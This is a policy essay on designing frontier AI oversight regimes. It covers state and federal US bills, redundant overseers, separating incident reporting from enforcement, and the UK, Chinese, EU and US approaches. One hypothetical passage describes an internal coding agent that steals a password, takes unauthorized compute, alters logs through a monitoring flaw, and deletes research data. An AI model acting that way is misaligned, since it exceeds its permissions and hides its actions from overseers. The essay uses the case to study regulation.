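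State frontier laws do not fit these predictions well. Several states quickly wrote similar bills instead of waiting or trying very different things. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in California, New York and Michigan turned to transparency requirements with several features in common, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. New York's legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions in Congress's June draft then copied SB 53 almost word for word.

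This spread shows which rules can pass, but not that they reduce danger. When Illinois legislators passed their bill, California's law had been in force for only about five months, so they had almost no results to learn from.

Waiting longer would provide only weak evidence of whether a rule works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A rule might, if it works, cut each developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, or 50 developer-years, the chance of no catastrophe would then be about 78% if the rule works and 61% if it is useless. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the rule works should be only 56% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

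Researchers also have no comparison group. A study of health insurance can compare children in one state with children in another, but the same five developers operate under the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. If one of them becomes more careful, researchers can't easily tell which state's law was responsible.

States can still learn how well their procedures work, because companies publish documents and report incidents far more often than they cause disasters. Bullock reports that xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, so a duty to publish does not ensure that the contents are useful. The June draft addressed this by letting the Commerce Department set minimum standards of quality. California's officials later began to reconsider SB 53's definition of an incident, after the Hugging Face breach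 exposed the gap in it. In Illinois, Bullock notes, developers will pay their own auditors. If officials there recheck some of the audits, they could find out within a year or two whether the auditors are too lenient.

### Whether a second overseer helps

Even if states learn little from each other, they might catch dangers that federal officials miss. Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) defends this kind of duplication against reformers, who usually treat two agencies with the same job as waste. Landau pointed out that engineers build backup parts into aircraft, and argued that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts fail independently.

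Suppose each of two overseers misses a danger with probability *m*. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability *m*². If the mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability rises to

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 30%, a single overseer misses 30% of dangers, and two independent overseers both miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, so the second overseer helps half as much as an independent one would, and at a correlation of 1 it doesn't help at all.

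The second overseer may also raise false alarms. If each overseer would wrongly stop 10% of safe models, either can act alone, and their errors are independent, then 19% of safe models would be stopped (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Requiring both to agree would cut this to 1%, but the pair would then fail to stop 51% of dangerous models.

The extra halts are worth it only if danger is likely enough. In the earlier example, 5% of the models under suspicion are dangerous, a missed danger costs $100 billion and a mistaken halt costs $2 billion. An independent second overseer saves an average of $1.05 billion per model (0.05 × 0.21 × $100 billion) by catching missed dangers, and adds an average of $171 million (0.95 × 0.09 × $2 billion) in mistaken halts. If fewer than about 0.85% of the models were dangerous, the added mistaken halts would cost more than the second overseer saved.

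States could avoid most of that drawback by monitoring without the power to order a halt. If a state's investigators find a danger, they can send the evidence to the Secretary of Commerce and announce publicly that they have done so. A false alarm would then take up a few days of some officials' time. The weakness of this arrangement is that the Secretary may ignore a real danger.

Adding a second overseer can also make the first less careful. Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a study of security at nuclear facilities, where guards may pay less attention if they know others are on duty. If two overseers each relaxed until they missed 55% of dangers, about 30% would get past both, and the country would have paid for a second agency without any gain in safety.

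Banking shows what can happen when a national regulator removes state oversight. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017) used the change to study how the supply of credit affects the economy. It found that the exemption raised annual lending by about 11% between 2004 and 2006, and that lending, house prices and employment fell sharply afterwards. State rules had been preventing loans that the federal regulator was willing to allow. The evidence is good because the study could compare many counties, some with strict state laws and some without, but nobody will have data like that on frontier AI.

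The three frontier laws probably provide less redundancy than three independent laws would. They require nearly the same documents from the same companies, so if a developer leaves a danger out of its safety framework, all three states are likely to miss it. This similarity keeps compliance costs low but makes regulators more likely to make the same mistakes. States could still investigate independently while sharing the same paperwork. Each could accept one federal form, as California's law already allows for incident reports made under a suitable federal law, and still ask its own follow-up questions and hire its own experts.

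The June draft's sponsors offered a different kind of redundancy, a single standard with both federal and state enforcers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If a president's Justice Department refused to sue a friendly company, a state attorney general from the other party could sue instead. But having more enforcers would not fix gaps in the standard, since they would all apply the same rule.

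The July bill weakens even this protection. Under its section on independent assessments, a suit by the federal Attorney General pauses any state suit over the same violations. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue first and settle on lenient terms. Congress could close this gap by letting the state object to the settlement in court.

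### Whether the June draft was worse than no law

Bullock considers the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had published, but concludes that passing it unchanged would have done more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, a phrase no earlier federal statute uses. Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's effect rather than its label. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate.

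On that reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock lists Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic bias, and possibly many state laws on children's use of chatbots. The larger loss would have been laws that states had not yet written, because as models become more dangerous, states might pass rules in 2027 or 2028 that no legislature would have considered in 2026.

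In a defense that Trahan's office published before Bullock's article, the sponsors argued that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws instead of abolishing them. Bullock agrees that a one-for-one exchange would be very reasonable. But the sponsors' own list also included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft offered voluntary standards in place of the watermarking requirement.

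The sponsors had a better answer to Bullock's fear that the draft might lock in an inadequate framework indefinitely, because its preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Three years is still a long time in this field. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the rate used earlier, it would fall by a factor of 27 before the states could act again.

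Whether the bargain was a bad one depends heavily on how well the Commerce Department would have run the new system. Suppose good administration would prevent 10% of the expected harm from frontier models and poor administration 2%, while the blocked state laws would have prevented 4%. If *w* is the chance of good administration, the draft is better than nothing when

10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 4,

or when *w* is above 25%. Bullock doubts that Secretary Lutnick would have made the work a priority, but also thinks that a weak start would leave a legal structure for a more willing administration to use. That second point makes the draft look better over ten years than over three. Someone who expects the most dangerous models to arrive within three years should put more weight on what the states could have done in the meantime.

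The political reply to Bullock is that no federal law could pass without preemption. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and Jung argues that no preemption law will pass without a bipartisan compromise. The June draft's breadth might have been worth tolerating if the only alternative had been no law. But it proved unnecessary, because seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and a new emergency power. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In return, the July bill gave up some things, including the three-year limit, the whistleblower section and the authorized budget. It would let states regulate far more subjects than the June draft would, but permanently bar them from regulating the three it preempts.

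A floor, as in the November proposals, would remove Bullock's main objection but could bring back the patchwork. Congress could compromise by following the rule for car exhaust and allowing one stricter state rulebook for frontier developers, which other states could adopt but not alter. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, and one state could still respond to a danger that Congress had missed. But the arrangement would need better protection than California's car standards have had. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of the state's waivers, including the one for its plan to phase out sales of new gasoline cars.

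## How the choices affect one another

A decision about redundancy can also affect security and candor. Suppose Congress lets one state keep stricter rules for frontier developers. The state's investigators might catch a danger that federal officials missed. But they also need to read the developers' incident reports, so there is another copy to steal and another office that might sue developers over what they admit. Developers respond by writing shorter reports, and both governments learn less.

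Most choices in a frontier regime have side effects like these, so legislators cannot settle the conflicts one at a time.

### The main links

Developers report fewer flaws to a regulator that can halt their models, so the regulator has less information when it writes its orders. The developer in the earlier example, which had immunity from fines but only a 20% chance of discovery, reported a flaw only if the expected cost of a halt was below $2.5 million.

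Suppose again that reporting a known problem has a 10% chance of leading to a halt. Officials who have read many reports know which feature to suspend, so a halt costs the developer only $20 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $2 million, which is low enough that developers report and officials keep learning. Officials who have read few reports can only suspend the whole model, which costs $100 million. The expected cost is then $10 million, so developers don't report and officials don't learn. The same law could lead to either pattern, so an overly broad halt in its first year might discourage reporting for a long time.

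Developers are more willing to report if they trust that their reports will stay confidential. But if officials also keep their orders secret, outsiders can't check whether those officials treat their friends and critics alike. Publishing the orders while withholding the reports solves most of this problem, but an order that gives proper reasons will reveal some of what the developer admitted.

Rules that officials can change quickly leave more room for capture and abuse, especially if the rules are secret and outsiders can't object to changes. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from those who know the technology best, usually the developers.

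Short-lived orders protect developers from abuse, but they also give officials a reason to collect more sensitive information. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, halting a model for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. Officials would have to write four full findings, each based on current facts and requiring new tests and logs.

The table shows how five design choices affect four of the criteria.

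| Design choice | Power to halt | Resistance to abuse | Candor | Security of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency receives reports and halts models | Depends: it acts fast but hears less | Harm: no other office checks the evidence | Harm: a report can lead straight to a halt | Help: only one agency holds the files |
| Reports, rules and orders are all secret | Depends: more reports, but no outside experts to correct mistakes | Harm: outsiders cannot compare cases | Help: a report does less damage to a company's reputation | Help: fewer people read the files |
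| A second overseer has full access | Help: it may catch what the first misses | Help: it can contradict a pretext | Harm: another office may sue | Harm: another copy to steal |
| Officials can change rules quickly | Help: the rules cover new dangers sooner | Harm: officials can aim a rule at a critic | Depends: officials can add leniency or withdraw it | Depends: officials can tighten security or demand more data |
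| Orders expire quickly | Harm: an order may lapse while the danger remains | Help: officials must keep justifying a pretext | Help: a report risks a shorter halt | Harm: each renewal needs fresh evidence |

Legislators can remove some of the harms by changing a detail. For example, a second overseer creates no new copy of the developer's files if it reads them at the developer's office. Other harms are harder to remove. As long as the agency that reads a report can halt the model, the report can harm the company however the law is worded.

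### One incident under two regimes

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model as a coding agent inside the company. The agent finds an employee's password, uses it to take unauthorized computing time, and edits the logs to hide this. It can edit them because of a fault in monitoring software that two other developers also use. As Kwon and Casper point out, internal use gives outsiders few signs of trouble, so officials will probably learn of the incident only if someone at the company tells them.

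In the combined regime, one agency receives reports, imposes fines and halts models. On day 1 an engineer finds the altered logs. On day 2 the company's lawyers tell staff to stop writing about the logs until the lawyers have worked out whether the law requires a report. On day 9 the company files two vague sentences about unauthorized computing. The report doesn't explain what went wrong, so the next day the agency suspends all internal use of the model.

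The company then communicates only through lawyers, and inspectors don't get the full logs until day 24. The inspectors trace the fault, replace the halt with limits on the agent's permissions, and warn the other two developers on day 25. One had a similar incident three weeks before this one and told nobody. At the other, an agent has already used the fault to hide a break-in at a supplier.

The split regime has a reporting body that cannot issue fines or order halts, an enforcement agency that can do both, and a court that must review any halt within five days. Companies cannot be fined for incidents they report promptly. The company sends the reporting body a full account on day 2. Its analysts recognize the fault because the developer with the similar incident reported it three weeks earlier. On day 5 they warn every developer without naming either company, and all three soon repair the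 software.

The case then slows down because the reporting body may refer it to the enforcement agency only if the danger is imminent, and its analysts argue until day 9 about whether it is. On day 8, while they are still arguing, the agent takes another password and deletes a month of research data. Enforcement staff have never seen the file and need two days to understand it. On day 11 they bar the agent from handling passwords, and on day 16 a judge who has seen the logs confirms the order.

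The combined regime heard about the incident late and learned little about it, but acted within a day of hearing. The split regime knew nearly everything about the incident on day 2 but took nine more days to restrict the agent.

How much those nine days matter depends on how common hidden incidents are. Suppose a hidden incident goes on for 100 days before anybody stops it. The combined regime stops a reported incident after 3 days and the split regime after 10. If developers report 30% of incidents to the combined agency, the average incident lasts

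0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.9 days.

If they report 80% to the separate body, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 days. The split regime would do better even if it raised reporting only from 30% to 33%, so the benefit of more candor usually outweighs a week's delay.

The result reverses for fast dangers. If an incident does all its damage by day 5, the combined regime prevents some of that damage in 30% of cases, while the split regime never prevents any. A split regime therefore needs a way to refer urgent cases within hours, even if its analysts are still unsure.

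### How the United States split nuclear regulation

The best-known American case of separating functions involved the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1971, experiments raised doubts about the systems meant to cool a reactor core in an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the AEC published interim safety criteria before its task force had finished studying the problem, to avoid losing public confidence and delaying licenses. Critics objected that an agency promoting the industry could not be trusted to regulate it.

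*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the government split the Atomic Energy Commission. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and in January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation while another agency took over research and development. Officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer easily overrule the safety regulators. The split has lasted, despite an attempt to dismantle the NRC in the early 1980s.

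But a law that moves officials to a new agency may not change their outlook for a long time, and the NRC kept some of its predecessor's habits. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) quotes an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

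Separating promotion from regulation reduces one source of capture, but it doesn't make companies more candid. After the split, plant owners still sent their incident reports to the agency that could impose stricter rules on them, and the Kemeny Commission found that owners and suppliers often had a strong financial reason not to evaluate or report safety problems.

The FRONTIER Act does not fully separate promoting the industry from overseeing it, or receiving incident reports from enforcement. It would place AI oversight in the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American business. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, incident reports would go to the Under Secretary and only the Secretary could order a halt. But the Under Secretary works for the Secretary. New York's RAISE Act has a similar weakness. Kwon and Casper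 note that the office receiving incident reports may pass them to other government bodies, including the Attorney General.

### How aviation separated reports from punishment

Before NASA took over aviation's reporting system, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran its own. After six months the FAA's system had received no reports, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, and the airline pilots' union said that reports could not go to the FAA. Pilots also remembered an earlier study of near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that its contributors believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data.

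NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years. The FAA program had already promised some protection from punishment, so having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a great deal. However, the FAA also strengthened the immunity and won the support of pilots' organizations, so NASA's involvement doesn't fully explain the number of reports.

The FAA soon complained that the immunity was hindering enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 it completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116 because of the immunity, about a quarter of the total. At that time, one person's report protected everyone involved in the event. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

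In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the immunity while keeping reports anonymous. Pilots, controllers and members of Congress objected, and the FAA settled for protecting only the person who filed the report. People kept filing reports, with 94,302 in 2017 according to AOPA. This suggests that a reporting system can keep people's trust without protecting everyone named in its reports, though it doesn't prove that the narrower immunity was harmless, because air traffic also grew enormously in the meantime.

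An AI reporting body could copy this by protecting the developer that reports an incident but not a supplier that hid its role. The body should also have its own budget, because an enforcement agency that paid for it but disliked it could cut off its funding. The FAA still pays for the reporting system that NASA runs.

### What separation costs

Separate offices have to pass cases to each other, and they are sometimes slow to do it. About 28% of the enforcement failures that the FAA blamed on immunity actually happened because the agency did not, or could not, ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. Bond also complained that much of NASA's information was nearly a year old when it reached the FAA, and that his staff could not verify it because the reports came without names.

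The warnings before Three Mile Island show a worse failure. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut off emergency cooling by mistake, much as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had sent none when the accident happened thirteen months later. The NRC published an account of the Davis-Besse incident but listed it under "valve malfunction" and left out the operators' mistake.

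An NRC inspector also raised the issue and got no action for about five months. The inspector then went directly to two commissioners, who took the complaint seriously, but the meeting took place only a week before the accident. Three Mile Island itself was still stuck between two NRC divisions 13 months after getting its license. The division that supervised working reactors could refuse to take over a plant with unresolved safety questions.

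These handovers failed inside a single company and a single agency, so merging agencies would not have prevented them. The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator, whose main duties would include making the offices share what they knew. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more authority. The NRC also set up an office to study incidents across all plants, which nobody had been doing systematically.

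A more recent case shows that an agency can have warnings and the power to act on them, yet fail to act. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). After one near miss, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the FAA did neither, and closed part of the route only after the crash.

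The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was the first to draw attention to this pattern of close calls, which it found only after 67 people had died. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, partly so that it could criticize the department that includes the FAA. The board was not responsible for any helicopter routes, which probably made it easier to blame the FAA. It investigates accidents and can recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or change a flight route.

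OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal AI law has a similar limit. A government center would have to evaluate the strongest models before release but could not block them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Separating the evaluator from the release decision protects companies from an overzealous tester, but under this plan no official would have the power to act on a bad result.

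A split regime can reduce these problems by specifying who must answer each warning and how soon. For example, the enforcement agency could have three days to accept a referral or reject it in writing, with a copy to a cleared legislative committee. A named official could follow each case from the first report to the final decision, so that nobody had to learn the file again. Both rules would add work, and the copy would be another document to protect, though it could omit technical details.

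Neither rule would remove a developer's main reason to stay silent about a very dangerous model. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to other agencies with the names attached, and an AI reporting body would likewise have to refer imminent dangers to officials who can halt the model. A developer that expects this referral has almost as much reason to hide the danger as it would if one agency both collected reports and halted models. Separation, like leniency, therefore encourages reporting most for near misses and moderate faults.

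## Can one regime do well on every criterion?

In the coding-agent example, neither regime both learned enough and acted in time, though a better design might do both. Some people think every country will have to choose which criteria to do badly on, while others think a well-built regime can do well on all ten.

### The case that a country must choose

The argument for having to choose has three steps:

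- A power that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one.
- Nobody can reliably tell in advance which of the two officials will use it for.
- So the more power officials have, the more exposed the country is to abuse.

Few people dispute that officials can misuse a halting power. The argument depends on how hard it is to tell good uses from bad ones. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. This is good evidence against tight controls on chips. An order against one named model is easier to judge, because a court can read the evidence and engineers can repeat the tests.

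The court doesn't have to be right every time, either. Let *A* be the harm that abusive orders would do if nobody reviewed them, and *u* the share of this harm that gets past review. The expected harm is *Au*. Suppose Congress gives officials broader powers, which doubles *A*, but also gives the court technical staff, who cut *u* from 50% to 20%. The expected harm falls from 0.5*A* to 2 × 0.2 × *A* = 0.4*A*, even though officials have more power, so the last step of the argument doesn't always follow.

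The argument is stronger for the conflict between halting and candor. A developer with a very dangerous model fears a halt even if officials are honest, so a court that catches every abusive order would not make the developer more willing to report. The argument also holds for much of the conflict between adaptability and durability, because the legislators who write a procedure for changing rules can't know who will use it ten years later.

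### The case that a country can do well on everything

Optimists claim that a country could improve most existing regimes on some criteria without making them worse on others. They add that governments can separate functions that conflict when one office performs them, and that better staff, testing tools and courts improve what any design can achieve.

Plenty of evidence shows that present regimes miss opportunities to improve. For example, the US government could publish its review framework without the sensitive thresholds. But one regime rarely matches or beats another on all ten criteria, because most improvements on one criterion make a regime slightly worse on another. Improvements may also be politically infeasible. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

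Separating functions helps mainly with near misses and moderate faults, and better tools help most with the conflict between access and security. But the tradeoffs can also get worse. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If models improve faster than the methods for testing them, a regime that stays the same will get worse at judging the models.

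Some optimists have a different conflict in mind, the one between safety and innovation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to win an AI race, because a technical lead doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation. Even if Abiri is right that safety need not hold back innovation, it wouldn't follow that a regulator can halt models freely and still hear about every flaw.

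People who think one regime can do well on every criterion and people who think tradeoffs are unavoidable often disagree less than they seem to. A regime that scores 7 on every criterion does well on all of them, but it may be impossible to raise any score to 10 without lowering another. Whether a country should want that regime depends on how it combines the scores into an overall judgment.

### Three ways to combine scores

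We can compare three imaginary regimes. Adviser is an expert body that tests models but cannot issue orders. Agency is a regulator that can halt a model immediately, after which a court reviews the decision. Commander is a minister who can halt any model without giving reasons.

| Regime | Power to halt | Resistance to abuse | Security of information | Candor | Public accountability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
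| Adviser | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Agency | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Commander | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 |

All three are efficient, since each beats each of the others on at least one criterion.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects its importance, and adds the results:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅.

If the five criteria have equal weights, Adviser scores highest. If halting instead has weight *w* and the other four criteria share the rest equally, Adviser scores 9 − 7*w*, Agency 6.5 − 0.5*w* and Commander 4.75 + 4.25*w*. Adviser scores highest until *w* reaches about 38%, and Commander scores highest above that. Agency doesn't score highest at any value of *w*, because one of the two extreme regimes always makes up for its weakness with high scores elsewhere.

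*Minimum standards* rule out any regime that scores too low on even one criterion. Somebody has to choose the minimum, and the choice can decide the outcome. Only Agency passes if the minimum is 5, but all three regimes pass at 2 and none passes at 8. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds.

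*Priority for irreversible harms* means comparing regimes first on the criteria that protect against damage nobody can undo, and using the other criteria only to break ties. If that damage is a catastrophe caused by a model, the power to halt comes first and Commander wins. But thedavidsj fears that a government with great power over AI could entrench itself permanently. Anyone who shares that fear would put resistance to abuse first, and Adviser would win. Strict priority can also be reckless, because if halting came first, a regime that scored 9.1 on halting and zero on everything else would rank above Commander.

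A more basic flaw of the weighted sum is that it treats criteria as substitutes when some of them only work together. If a regime learns of a danger with probability *i* and, having learned of it, acts in time with probability *a*, it stops the danger with probability *ia*. A regime with *i* = 95% and *a* = 10% stops 9.5% of dangers, and one with 50% for both stops 25%. Yet the first has the higher average, 52.5% against 50%, because its high score for information makes up for its low score for action.

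A legislature could avoid the worst of these problems by setting minimum scores for halting and abuse, then using a weighted sum to choose among the regimes that meet them. It would still have to argue about the minimums and weights, but strengths elsewhere could not make up for a fatal weakness on either criterion.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's is the real regime closest to Adviser. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how, by 2022, the government had decided to have existing regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. After ChatGPT appeared, the government founded AISI in 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced models. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of these models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that the country still had no legislation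 on frontier AI safety.

AISI tests models that developers choose to share. It cannot fine a company or halt a model, so a developer risks little by showing it a problem, and a minister would struggle to use it to punish a critic. The institute has also attracted skilled staff and can change its tests without new legislation. But because testing is voluntary, Britain has no guarantee of access. In 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not test some models before release despite developers' promises, according to Computer Weekly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that cooperation also doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than they do.

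Several groups want to add legal powers but disagree about who should hold them. MLex (2026) summarizes a July report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns against making AISI itself a regulator, because AISI would no longer be a trusted technical body. A separate regulator could act on AISI's findings without giving AISI any powers. Developers might then become more guarded with AISI, but probably less than if AISI could punish them.

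On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

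Burnham told members of Parliament that the experts might be embedded inside AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Such experts could see how the companies use AI internally without taking files away, but they might become too friendly with company staff. The guardrails mostly concern developers' conduct and include no protection against officials who abuse their powers.

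Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. This order makes some sense, because Britain has limited power over foreign companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most developers of the strongest models are headquartered in the United States or China. But a G20 agreement could take years, and in the meantime AISI would still depend on developers' goodwill.

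Parliament could improve the regime with almost no downside by requiring any developer that offers a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it before release, and leaving enforcement to another body. Little would change for developers that already cooperate, and AISI would hold no more of their information than it does now. A developer that objected could keep its model out of Britain, but it would lose customers there, and AISI would be no worse off than when a developer refuses access today.

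### China

China's regime is closer to Commander. Its main rules for chatbots and similar products are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must explain its training data and how its algorithm works. If the company breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, officials can suspend the service.

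These powers let the government stop a public product quickly, but leave gaps in its knowledge of catastrophic risks. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test. Most concern the text a model produces, such as political dissent or discrimination, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon, so a model could pass its assessment and still be very dangerous.

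Chinese officials can also change rules quickly. They published a draft of the 2023 measures in April and the final version three months later. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes how academics, think tanks and companies influence such rules. But no opposition party, free press or independent court can force ministries to listen.

The consequences became visible in November 2020, when regulators stopped the record share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulators the month before. The company's lending raised real concerns, so the halt may have been justified, but outsiders had no good way to tell. *Agility over Stability* (2022), by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that China also used its enforcement against internet platforms to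 push large companies towards technologies such as AI and driverless cars. Using a power for unrelated goals is abuse as defined here, even if the goals are popular.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict running certain models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases. The controls would give officials another power over companies, but the open-source exemption would leave a large gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which are hard to control after release.

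A state could improve its regime with almost no tradeoff by publishing written reasons, with sensitive details removed, whenever officials suspend or refuse to register a frontier model. Officials could publish the reasons after a suspension, so they could still act just as quickly. Leaders would lose the freedom to act without explaining themselves, which they may value, but that freedom makes abuse easy and is not a benefit under any criterion on the list.

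### The European Union and the United States

The EU's binding rules give its regime broad coverage and durability but make it slower, and developers don't know whether the rules cover accidents in internal tests. The Commission could publish a schedule of lower fines for breaches that companies report themselves. A discount of the right size would make companies more candid without weakening deterrence.

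The United States has most of the leading developers and, as the June order showed, can halt a model within hours. But it gives up protection against abuse and much public accountability, because officials improvise their powers and keep the review framework secret. Congress could require written reasons for every order restricting a frontier model, under any statute, without delaying a halt.

None of these four changes would bring its regime close to the top score on every criterion, but they show that all four governments can still improve something before they have to trade one criterion off against another.

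### How the choice depends on circumstances

A country that has made the cheap improvements still has to decide how much power to give its regulator. Suppose it is choosing between an advisory institute and an agency that can halt models. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe each year under the institute alone, and suppose the agency would prevent 40% of these catastrophes. If *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, *g* the yearly chance of an abusive order and *A* the harm from such an order, the agency is the better choice when

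0.4*cD* > *gA*.

If a catastrophe does $100 billion of harm, as in the earlier examples, and an abusive order does $20 billion because it frightens other companies too, the agency is better when *c* is more than half of *g*. Someone who expects an abusive order in one year out of ten should want the agency only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5% a year. If abuse could help a ruler stay in power permanently and did as much harm as the catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 25%.

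The value of *g* should reflect future governments as well as the present one. If the yearly chance of an abusive order is 2% under today's leaders and 18% under their rivals, and each side governs half the time, the average is 10%. People who trust the current government may therefore have good reason to want strong courts.

The power to order a quick halt is most useful when a danger develops over days or weeks. If the danger takes months to develop, officials often have time to persuade the company or go to court first. If a model could do its damage within minutes of release, a halt would come too late, so the regime would need testing and approval before release, and secure containment during the tests.

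| Beliefs about catastrophe | If the government is trustworthy | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, within minutes or hours | Approval by an agency before release | Approval by randomly assigned evaluators, with appeals to a court |
| Likely, over days or weeks | Immediate halts, with court review afterward | Immediate halts that lapse within days unless a judge confirms them |
| Likely, over months | An agency that can order changes after a hearing | Halts only by court order |
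| Unlikely | An expert institute with a legal right of access | Published safety plans and protected whistleblowers, without a halting power |

The number of developers affects both how much a halt achieves and how easily officials can misuse it. With five developers, a halt may remove the danger for a while, but officials can also easily single out a developer that criticizes them. If fifty developers had equally dangerous models, stopping one would achieve little, so the country would need rules for all of them and better defenses outside the AI industry.

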